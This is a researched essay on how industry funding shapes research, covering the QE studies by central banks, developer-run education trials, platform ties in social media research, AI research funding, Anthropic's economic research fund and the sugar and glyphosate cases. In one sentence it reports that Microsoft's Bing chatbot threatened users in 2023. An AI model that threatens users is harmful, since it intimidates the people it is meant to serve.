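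It is less clear that the extreme estimates should count for so little. All of them came from papers with a high share of central bank authors. A method that plays them down gives the better answer if they are flukes, but if working for a central bank occasionally leads people to publish very optimistic papers, the method removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. The five papers with the largest output effects had all been published, so they were not obviously poor work. Weale and Wieladek also have a stake in this, which they disclose, because they wrote papers in the sample while working at the Bank of England. They did confirm the findings on tone and careers.

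The career finding is based on only 33 cases, in which a central bank author's job rank changed, or could be confirmed, within five years of the paper's release. In these cases, an estimated effect on output that was larger by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the estimates vary) was associated with a later improvement of a little over half a rank, or roughly half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The link was no longer significant when Fabo and colleagues added authors with no recorded career change.

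Managers also have direct influence. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo's team, nine said that management reviewed every research paper before release, and two-thirds said that the head of research always had to approve it. Some of this review surely improves the papers, as Fabo and colleagues acknowledge.

A more charitable explanation is that economists who believe in policy intervention choose to work at central banks. Germany's Bundesbank provides a small test of this, because its leaders publicly opposed QE. Estimates of the peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points below academic estimates in papers with Bundesbank authors, and 0.44 points above them in papers from other euro-area central banks. A general belief in intervention would not explain this difference, though the Bundesbank might attract sceptics of QE in particular. The comparison is only suggestive,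 because just two Bundesbank papers studied output.

Of all the evidence outside medicine, this is the closest to the situation of AI companies' economists, who are also employees and whose managers can also hold back a paper. An AI company's preferred answer is often unclear, but the Bundesbank comparison shows a way to handle this. Researchers could record what each company's leaders had said in public before a paper came out, then check whether its findings agreed with those statements. Academics are not a neutral comparison group, however, because journals prefer significant results, which gives academics a reason to find that a policy had some effect. This could make the gap between academics and employees look smaller than the employees' true bias.

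### School programmes tested by their makers

American law encourages schools to buy programmes backed by good evidence, and the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal archive, collects studies that meet its quality standards. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares studies from the archive that a programme's developer ran or paid for with studies by independent researchers. These studies report an effect size, the gain in test scores measured in standard deviations, so that readers can compare results from different tests.

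After adjustments for features of the studies and programmes, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme. As with medicine's paired drug reviews, comparing studies of the same programme makes it hard to argue that the gap arises because developers sell better products. The abstract of the full article, in Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), also rejects that explanation.

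The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* gives more detail from a 2019 draft, which covered roughly 170 reading and maths studies, 96 independent and 73 linked to the developer. Results from the developer-linked studies were 70% larger overall, and about 80% larger across the 18 programmes that had studies of both kinds. The second comparison is more convincing, but 18 programmes is a small sample.

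Wolf suspects that developers often leave a disappointing trial unpublished and call it a pilot. A researcher with a government or foundation grant usually has to report to the funder whatever the result. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold more results, but they could not establish why.

Other differences come from how the studies are done. One developer dropped some pupils from the group using its programme after pupils were randomly assigned, which can make a programme look better if the weaker pupils are dropped. Developers also tend to write their own tests. In a review of 645 education studies that Best Evidence summarises, effects were about twice as large on tests written by the experimenters as on independent ones. A test that closely matches a programme's lessons may show large gains that don't appear on the exam every pupil takes.

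The 1.7 is a ratio of effect sizes, while medicine's 1.27 for single studies is a ratio of how often results favour the product, so they can't be used to rank the two fields. The education studies had passed a quality screen, but their results still differed by who paid for them, as the results of drug trials do. A company that sells an AI tutor and tests it on pupils is in the same position as these developers. Any bias in those tests will carry over into reviews of the evidence on AI tutors, and reviewers may not know which tests to distrust. Wolf often had to contact researchers to find out whether a developer had paid for a study.

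### Social media research in leading journals

The study closest to the technology industry is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). It looked at who has ties to the platforms and what they study, but did not compare results.

Researchers collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for funding from, employment by, or collaboration with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A paper had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had such a link within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, which is three to five years depending on the journal.

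About 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie, but a reader could have found one in the paper, including in the acknowledgements and author affiliations, in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

The definition is broad enough to count a link to Google even if the paper is about Twitter, on the grounds that findings about social media can affect every platform. The most common tie was a past collaboration, and an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may honestly not consider that a conflict of interest. But the search must have missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman's team checked journal editors' CVs, they found that the public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

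Ties to companies were concentrated among prominent researchers. 21% of authors had a tie, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company data and money may help researchers become prominent.

About a third of the academic editors also had ties, and they handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of these ties appeared in the published papers. In 11% of the papers handled by editors with ties, an author was a recent or current coauthor of the editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no such cases among editors without ties. About 30% of the 82 referees who had agreed to be named had ties recent enough to declare, although they may have told the editors privately.

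Bak-Coleman's team estimated that 80% of the papers had an industry tie through an author, editor or referee. The figure was 66% for authors and editors alone. The higher estimate assumes that each paper had two anonymous referees with the same rate of ties as the named ones, so 66% is the safer number to quote.

They then sorted the papers into five topics based on the sources the papers cited in common. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines. Such papers were scarce in research on platform dynamics, the topic closest to how the platforms work. The other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks) had about the expected share.

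This pattern would suit the platforms, because it directs attention to users' mistakes and away from product design. But the companies didn't necessarily cause it. They may have drawn researchers toward the topic, or funded people already working on it. Papers on misinformation may also need platform data or company partners more often than other papers do.

The study does not measure whether the findings are biased, so it cannot provide a social media equivalent of the medical risk ratios. An experiment on false headlines by a researcher with Meta funding could be sound, and the data don't show whether its conclusion was more favorable to the company than an independent experiment's would have been. The study also covers only a few prestigious journals. The team kept its dataset private because the records would identify individuals, which makes the coding hard for outsiders to check.

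Even these critics have some industry connections, which they declare in the paper. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and the same two belong to a research centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft.

### Research on AI itself

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite earlier work showing that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. AI companies'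 policy reviews draw on research into these subjects.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, studied 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had an author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The field's main professional body did not require a conflict-of-interest statement at its conferences, though academic journals usually do.

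Neither study compares the findings of company and independent papers, so neither measures whether industry funding affects the results of AI research. A high citation rate is not evidence of bias, since companies have the data and computing power to do work that others want to cite.

Researchers could use the education study's method to measure the effect of industry funding directly. They would look for AI tools whose effect on productivity both the developer and outsiders had tested, then compare the effect sizes for the same tool. They would have to match the users' experience, the kind of task and the model version, since a coding assistant can change a lot in a year. Otherwise, a gap between company and independent studies could reflect better models or easier tasks as much as the sponsor's influence.

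Until someone makes that comparison, a reader has to rely on an estimate from another field. Education is the nearest match for a company's trials of its own product, and central banking is the nearest match for staff economists' work on AI and jobs, though the size of the effect in central banking is disputed.

### How readers respond

Bias in research does less damage if readers correct for it. In autumn 2023, Barrios and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from leading research networks, to test whether they do. Each person read short descriptions of nine research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a conflict of interest, or in a few cases a reassuring fact, and said how much it changed their trust.

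Conflicts of interest lowered trust by 28% on average. For findings in economics, the fall was 34% among the public and 25% among the leading economists. These percentages are imprecise because people answered in words, and the researchers chose to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. Comparisons between different conflicts are more reliable than the overall level.

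The amount of money mattered surprisingly little. A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37% and one of $1 million by 44%. Control over data mattered far more:

- When a study relied on a company's private data, trust fell by 27% if the results favoured the industry and by 13% if they did not.
- When the company that supplied the data could review the results before release, trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey.
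- When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12%.

The fall in trust understates how much value a paper loses when it has a conflict, because readers already suspect that some papers have one. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula. If r is the fall in trust and λ (lambda) is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict, a conflicted paper loses r / (1 − λ(1 − r)) of its value. In the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, 39% of recent papers had a potential conflict. With r at 0.28 and λ at 0.39, a conflicted paper loses 39% of its value.

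Barrios's team used the QE papers to try to work out whether readers discount by the right amount. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and 5% of studies of a false claim find an effect anyway. A significant finding is then 94% likely to be right. If bias turns half of the would-be null results into significant ones, the likelihood falls to 63%. On these assumptions, readers who know that 60% of QE papers come from central banks should lower their trust in a paper by 16% when they learn that it is one of them.

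The nearest case in the survey was an economist who had testified for the US government in a merger case. Trust fell by 8% when the description left out the fee and by 21% when it included one. The calculated 16% falls between them, which is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that bias explains the whole difference in how often central bankers and academics found significant effects, which Fabo and colleagues do not claim.

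Respondents may also have been unusually alert to conflicts. They knew the survey's subject, and many of the economists got invitations in the name of Luigi Zingales, a coauthor who had published on economists' conflicts of interest. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied. Barrios's team found no sign that this skewed the results, since economists and the public reacted almost identically to conflicts in science.

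### What disclosure can and cannot do

In the survey, every reader saw the disclosure and was asked to think about it. In practice, many conflicts go undeclared, as the social media study found, and readers may overlook those that are disclosed. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers in two economics journals. This may be because editors screen out weak conflicted papers, or because other economists don't discount conflicted papers.

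Barrios and colleagues describe a test from medicine that is closer to real decisions. Disclosing an author's conflict made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a list of important research for family doctors, a much smaller penalty than the 39% from the survey. Barrios's team thinks the list understates the loss, because colleagues hesitate to punish a powerful author.

Economists are also more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own specialty, where they are best able to judge a paper's methods. When an author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a trading company, financial economists lowered their trust in a paper on trading strategies by 15%, while specialists in industrial competition lowered theirs by 36%. When the author was a paid expert witness for a company in a supermarket merger case, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among the competition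 specialists. If economists who study AI behave the same way, they may be too lenient towards colleagues at AI companies, with whom many of them share data and attend conferences.

A general discount also penalises careful authors. Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought their profession disclosed conflicts properly. When readers distrust disclosure statements, independent researchers lose credibility too. Barrios and colleagues conclude that stricter disclosure rules would help but leave the underlying incentives in place, because the author keeps the fee or the exclusive data while the whole field bears the loss of trust.

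Disclosure statements are often vague on the points that mattered most in the survey. They may mention that a data provider could review a paper but omit the terms. Readers of an AI company's own review know who employs its authors, but not whether managers asked for changes or whether the company commissioned other reviews and never released them.

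## How funding shapes the question

A review can be accurate and still serve its sponsor if the sponsor influenced the question. In 1971 the United States launched a national research programme on tooth decay. In *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) used internal documents to trace how the sugar industry steered the programme towards remedies other than eating less sugar. A careful reviewer of the resulting studies could have ranked those remedies correctly and still said almost nothing about cutting sugar.

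Reading the pooled estimate instead of the conclusion doesn't help here, because the estimate may be sound and the problem is that nobody tried to estimate other effects.

### What goes into a question

The choice of which remedy to study usually matters most. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write reviews, points out that drug companies pay for research on treatments rather than prevention, which would shrink their market. Coca-Cola paid for research on physical activity, which helped distract from sugary drinks. Exercise is good for people, so the individual studies may well have been right. The guide also accepts that companies fund reviews that answer useful questions.

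Industry funding can also affect what a trial compares a drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A doctor choosing between two companies' drugs learns little from these trials.

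The choice of comparison can also shape the findings of policy reviews. Suppose a retraining course costs $10,000 per person and raises earnings by $1,500 a year. The course works compared with no help, but the extra earnings would take almost seven years to exceed a $10,000 cash payment to each worker, if the gain lasts that long. Reviewers who compare the course only with no help can truthfully report that retraining works.

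The choice of which outcomes and people to review matters too. If trainees take jobs that would have gone to other applicants, their earnings rise while total employment stays the same, so training will look better in a review of trainees' earnings than in a review of total employment. A review of workers who lose their jobs leaves out young people who were never hired. In its August 2026 review, Anthropic asks whether retraining would help displaced workers, which takes the displacement as given.

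Finally, someone decides how much proof to require before acting. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent harm H if a feared risk is real, and the probability that the risk is real is p. The rule is worth adopting when p × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/H. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm is worth adopting if the risk has more than a 1% chance of being real. A restriction that costs $500 million and could prevent the same harm is worth adopting only if the chance is more than 50%. Reviewers who ask only whether the harm has been proved require the same very high probability for both rules, which benefits those who would have to comply.

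### Research agendas in other industries

Every review leaves things out, so one narrow question is weak evidence of a sponsor's influence. To look for a wider pattern, Alice Fabbri and colleagues did a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without pooling it into one estimate. They searched three medical and scientific databases up to September 2017 for studies in any field on how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, and found 36.

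Nineteen of these compared the topics of studies with different sponsors. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, they showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that companies can sell. In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri gives the example of food companies, which typically fund work on single nutrients rather than whole diets. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but it has little commercial use for the finding that people should eat more vegetables.

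Another seven studies used companies' internal documents. These documents are the best evidence of intent, because they describe strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. But they usually become public through lawsuits or archives, so they probably over-represent industries with something to hide. The last ten studies used surveys and interviews of researchers, who were generally aware that funding could influence their priorities.

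The scoping review doesn't give an overall figure for how far sponsors shift research topics, so there is no equivalent of the risk ratios for medical conclusions. In an earlier study by Fabbri, 40% of food-industry projects concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Those figures show what companies paid for, but measuring what the money changed would also require knowing what the same researchers would have studied without it.

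### The sugar industry's review of heart disease

The best-known commissioned question also involves sugar. In the mid-1960s a Harvard team led by the nutritionist Mark Hegsted finished a dairy-funded study that found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry, but the sugar industry heard about them and saw an opportunity to use them.

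In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, commissioned a Harvard group to review the literature on diet and heart disease. The foundation set the review's aim, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The review, by McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, appeared in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. It blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. It did not disclose the foundation's funding or role.

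Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published this history in 2016, using archival documents. They argued that the Harvard reviewers had applied a double standard, judging the evidence against sugar more harshly than the evidence against fat. Newspapers presented the story as proof that the industry had shifted the blame for heart disease.

The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, thought the claim that the sugar industry shifted blame to fat was badly overstated. According to CUNY SPH's summary of their case, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), food companies commonly funded nutrition research on both sides of the argument at the time, and journals did not require authors to disclose it. Most experts already blamed fat, and far less evidence pointed to sugar. The Harvard group had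 also just published results that hurt its dairy sponsors, which makes it hard to believe that funding determined its views.

The two sides then argued in the letters page of *Science*. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied that the Harvard authors' earlier beliefs were irrelevant to whether their review was biased. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer pointed to interviews in which members of Kearns's team had said the review helped derail the discussion of sugar for decades. They added that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the money.

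That last point is strong, and so is their evidence that the review did not settle the science, since the American Heart Association had already advised Americans to limit saturated fat. But even if the Harvard researchers believed everything they wrote, the problem remains that the foundation decided a review with this aim should exist and picked researchers whose results already suited the foundation. This is industrial selection, in which a sponsor funds honest researchers whose methods or topics already suit it. Checking the researchers' sincerity would not reveal it.

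The relationship may also have begun before the 1965 commission. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, an archival study from 2025, reports that the industry had quietly funded Stare's work since 1944. This doesn't show that money formed Stare's opinions, but it makes it seem less likely that the industry arrived late and happened upon a convenient result.

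The foundation could also end research on a question by withdrawing its funding. In the 1970s, according to Kearns and colleagues, it did this to a project after preliminary data strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood linked to heart disease, and it did not disclose the data. This seems more damaging than the 1967 review, because the review added support to a view that was already dominant, while the abandoned project might have supplied evidence that the other side lacked.

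### Which remedies Anthropic's fund will test

In June 2026 Anthropic announced an initial $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. The company set out its priorities in July, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026):

- **Workplaces:** experiments on how firms introduce AI, including designs developed with workers, and evaluations of tax credits for firms that retain staff.
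- **Transitions:** retraining, job placement, apprenticeships and education. One idea is a "fire drill" that rapidly expands selected programmes for job seekers across a state.
- **Income support:** reforms to unemployment insurance, help for people who have exhausted it, and long-running payments that are large enough to live on.
- **Shares in growth:** investment accounts, dividends from AI firms, and ways to raise the money for them.
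- **Public investment:** publicly funded jobs in fields such as teaching and community health, job guarantees, and help for the hardest-hit places.

The fourth priority includes taxes on AI's returns. Anthropic wants studies that compare taxes on corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and it says economists lack evidence on who would bear such taxes. The company has therefore kept some topics that might cost it money.

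None of the research directions listed under the five priorities concerns how a limit on the pace of deployment would work or what it would cost. This is odd, because Anthropic had backed rules on the pace of displacement in its policy framework a month earlier. It cited economic theory that a technology's rollout should be steered or sequenced when the disruption is large and governments cannot fully compensate the losers. In a separate framework on safety, Anthropic also backs government authority to block dangerous deployments.

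Comparing the fund with an outside list shows other gaps. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts responses into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" in the role of work. The fund covers buffers thoroughly and has a good deal on steers and shifts. It includes none of Brookings' main examples of brakes, such as laws that require human judgement in sensitive decisions, bans on using AI in place of certain professionals, and compulsory assessments before an employer automates jobs. It also lists no work on a shorter working week or on making firms disclose layoffs caused by AI. It does include taxes on automation and credits for keeping staff, which might slow displacement indirectly.

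An innocent explanation is that the fund favours randomised trials and large pilots, and no research institute can randomly assign a national limit on deployment. But economists often study laws they cannot randomise by comparing places that adopted them with places that did not. In 2025, Illinois barred the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and several other states are considering similar bills. Economists could compare employment in those professions across states.

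A study like that might be too cheap for the fund. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. The company says this is because it struggled to manage many small grants. But the minimum favours remedies that are expensive to test, such as training and cash payments, over laws that a few economists could study with public data. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its list, so a researcher could still ask for money to study brakes.

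At the expected grant sizes, $200 million would pay for between 7 and 40 projects. If they go well, a reviewer in 2030 will find large trials of retraining and income support and perhaps nothing comparable on limits to deployment. Even a reviewer independent of Anthropic who ranked the remedies by the strength of their evidence could then put the funded ones on top.

This is a prediction about the fund, not a measured sponsor effect. Public funders may also neglect research on slowing automation, and nobody seems to have counted how often they pay for it.

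### What company and university researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared AI safety research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They collected 9,439 of these institutions' papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability with help from an OpenAI model. They also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest high-risk uses, such as "clinician" or "misinformation".

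About 4% of the companies' papers touched on these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. Both groups seem to neglect them, companies somewhat more, though Strauss and colleagues describe this as severe neglect by companies. The table shows their counts and what share each is of the group's papers on generative AI. They divided each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of its authors at each.

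| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The gap comes mostly from medicine and misinformation, probably in part because universities have medical schools and companies generally don't. Accuracy makes up about twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. It covers invented facts and coding errors, which customers notice and complain about, so this fits Fabbri's finding that industry favours topics with commercial value. The numbers are small, though, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

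Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within it, the companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and gave less attention to what happens once people use them. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief among AI researchers that the greatest danger is models becoming too capable. That belief would influence research even without industry funding, and the data can't separate the two causes. In social media research, too, papers with industry ties concentrated on users' behaviour, and few examined how the platforms work.

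The choice of research topics matters more when one side has most of the money. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on whether people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them, despite lawsuits over these issues. The count is well over a year old and covers only eleven institutions. But anyone who reviewed those papers in early 2025 could have accurately reported finding no evidence of such harm.

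### How much proof to demand

How a government should respond to a finding like that depends on who has to prove what. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. The same year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

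Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, responded that the existing evidence is a poor guide because companies have too much control over it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. If regulators act only on proven harms, they will neglect whatever nobody has studied or disclosed.

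Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it relies on cases where the danger turned out to be real. Judging how often calls for more evidence are mistaken would also require counting the feared risks that never materialized.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence and cost little. In the earlier formula, a small C justifies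 action at a small p. They assert that the costs are low without estimating them, so companies can still dispute this claim.

They also raise a conflict of interest. The 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had cofounded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not specify the affiliations. Readers should have had this information, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Bommasani and most of the other authors were not among the five.

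Bommasani's side can reasonably reply that it demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised Newsom's government to consider transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. All three resemble items on Casper's list of fifteen process goals. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. They still disagree about whether a general call for evidence helps good regulation or mainly gives its opponents a respectable excuse.

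A limit on the pace of deployment is a substantive and expensive rule, so both camps could reasonably ask for strong evidence before a government adopts one. That makes the absence of such limits from Anthropic's research agenda more important. Anthropic's framework also sets different standards of proof for different remedies. It calls for investment accounts to begin before any disruption is visible, because they take years to grow, but would support rules on pace only once unemployment reaches about 10%. The difference is defensible, because slowing a useful technology too early would be costly, but it means that the case for a limit would have to wait for the harm the limit was supposed to prevent.

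## How funding shapes the choice and weighing of studies

Once reviewers have a question, they must decide which studies count as evidence and how much weight each one gets. A rule for these choices that sounds reasonable can change a review's average result a lot, even though funding in medicine has shifted reviews' conclusions more clearly than their results.

### One set of studies, several averages

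In an invented example, five equally precise studies estimate that a retraining programme changes participants' earnings by 4%, 3%, 2%, 0% and −1%. Because they are equally precise, each gets the same weight, and the average is 1.6%.

Suppose the reviewers include only articles from peer-reviewed journals, because referees catch mistakes. The two studies with the worst results are working papers, so they drop out and the average rises to 3%. The reviewers haven't changed any results, and many careful reviewers use this rule. But it favours favourable findings, because disappointing results are more likely to remain working papers.

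Leaving out the oldest studies would also change the average if those were the ones that found 4% and 3%. Using one-year results would raise it if the study that found no gain after three years had found a gain of 2% after one year.

| Reviewers' choice | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Include all five studies | (4 + 3 + 2 + 0 − 1) / 5 | 1.6% |
| Accept only peer-reviewed articles | (4 + 3 + 2) / 3 | 3.0% |
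| Search only the past ten years | (2 + 0 − 1) / 3 | 0.3% |
| Give the working papers half weight for low quality scores | (4 + 3 + 2 + 0 − 0.5) / 4 | 2.1% |
| Extract the one-year gain from the study that found 0% | (4 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 1) / 5 | 2.0% |

Each choice has a decent argument for it. Recent studies describe the current labour market better, for instance, and one-year gains may be the only figures that all five studies report. A sponsor who wanted retraining to look weak would prefer the ten-year rule, and one who wanted it to look strong would prefer the peer-review rule. Reviewers who know the results before they set the rules can favour either rule without noticing.

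Dropping studies can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose each study has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The squared distances of the five results from their average add up to 17.2, while chance alone would produce about 4. The usual formula for τ², the variance of the true effects, gives (17.2 − 4) / 4 = 3.3. The random-effects average is still 1.6%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2% to 3.4%, so the programme might have no effect. With only the top three studies, τ² is zero and the interval around 3% runs from 1.9% to 4.1%. A reader who skipped the text and looked only at this pooled estimate would see a clear, consistent gain.

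### Unpublished studies from the sponsor's files

Reviewers can include unpublished work to guard against journals' preference for positive findings, but they need someone to supply that work, and a sponsor will supply its own.

This happened with glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review by three scientists from outside the company, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that, under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Other researchers cited the review 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

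The three authors based their conclusion about cancer entirely on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Martin van den Berg, now the journal's co-editor-in-chief, later identified five other long-term studies in mice and rats, dated 1993 to 1999, that they had left out. Like Monsanto's studies, these had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

In 2017 a lawsuit over whether glyphosate causes cancer made internal emails public. In one, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, while outside scientists would just "edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* identifies the employee as the scientist William Heydens and dates the email to 2015.

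The New Lede also describes an email from May 2000 in which Monsanto official Lisa Drake thanked seven employees for three years of work that included writing. Drake planned to use the publication to defend Roundup around the world and to set it apart from generic competitors. This email is in some ways better evidence than Heydens's, because Drake wrote it when the review came out. But Drake was also praising a companion paper on environmental effects, and neither email shows which passages of the safety review the staff wrote.

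Williams's employer, New York Medical College, investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting (putting one's name to a paper that someone else wrote). In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, two academics who had traced the review's influence, asked the journal to retract it. Van den Berg retracted it that November. He cited its reliance on Monsanto's studies, apparent writing by Monsanto staff who were not credited, and possible undisclosed payments. He noted that Williams, the only surviving author, had not replied to him. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

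Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review properly disclosed Monsanto's involvement by thanking its scientists for "significant contributions" in the acknowledgements. Readers could have learned from this that Monsanto helped, but probably not that its staff may have drafted the text.

Later reviewers can also adopt an earlier team's selection of studies. In the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov says that New Zealand's health service cited the review in its 2024 guidelines. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, adds that a 2016 glyphosate review for the country's environmental regulator also cited it and reached a similar conclusion. Shaw infers that the older review influenced the newer one, though a citation alone can't show that. The US Environmental Protection Agency says it never relied on the older review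 for its conclusions on glyphosate, but The New Lede reports that the agency cited it.

### The case for reversing the retraction

In July 2026, 66 toxicologists and other scientists called on the journal to reinstate the review. Their reply, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues), gives a good explanation for the missing studies. Other companies owned them, so Monsanto could not hand them over, and Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed this limit in 2000. Borgert and colleagues also argue that regulators and expert panels later examined all the data, including the five missing studies, and reached similar conclusions.

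The ownership of the studies is a good reason to doubt that the three authors hid them, but it doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. Reviewers who can see only one company's cancer studies can report what those studies found, but they can't conclude that the product is safe in general.

The later assessments are relevant to whether glyphosate is safe, but some are less independent than others. They include a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the reply, and a 2016 report from four expert panels, with Williams as lead author, which the journal corrected in 2018. Retraction Watch reports that three of Williams's glyphosate papers were corrected that year because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. The regulators' own assessments are stronger support. Even so, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably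 carcinogenic in 2015, and researchers still disagreed in December 2026, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026).

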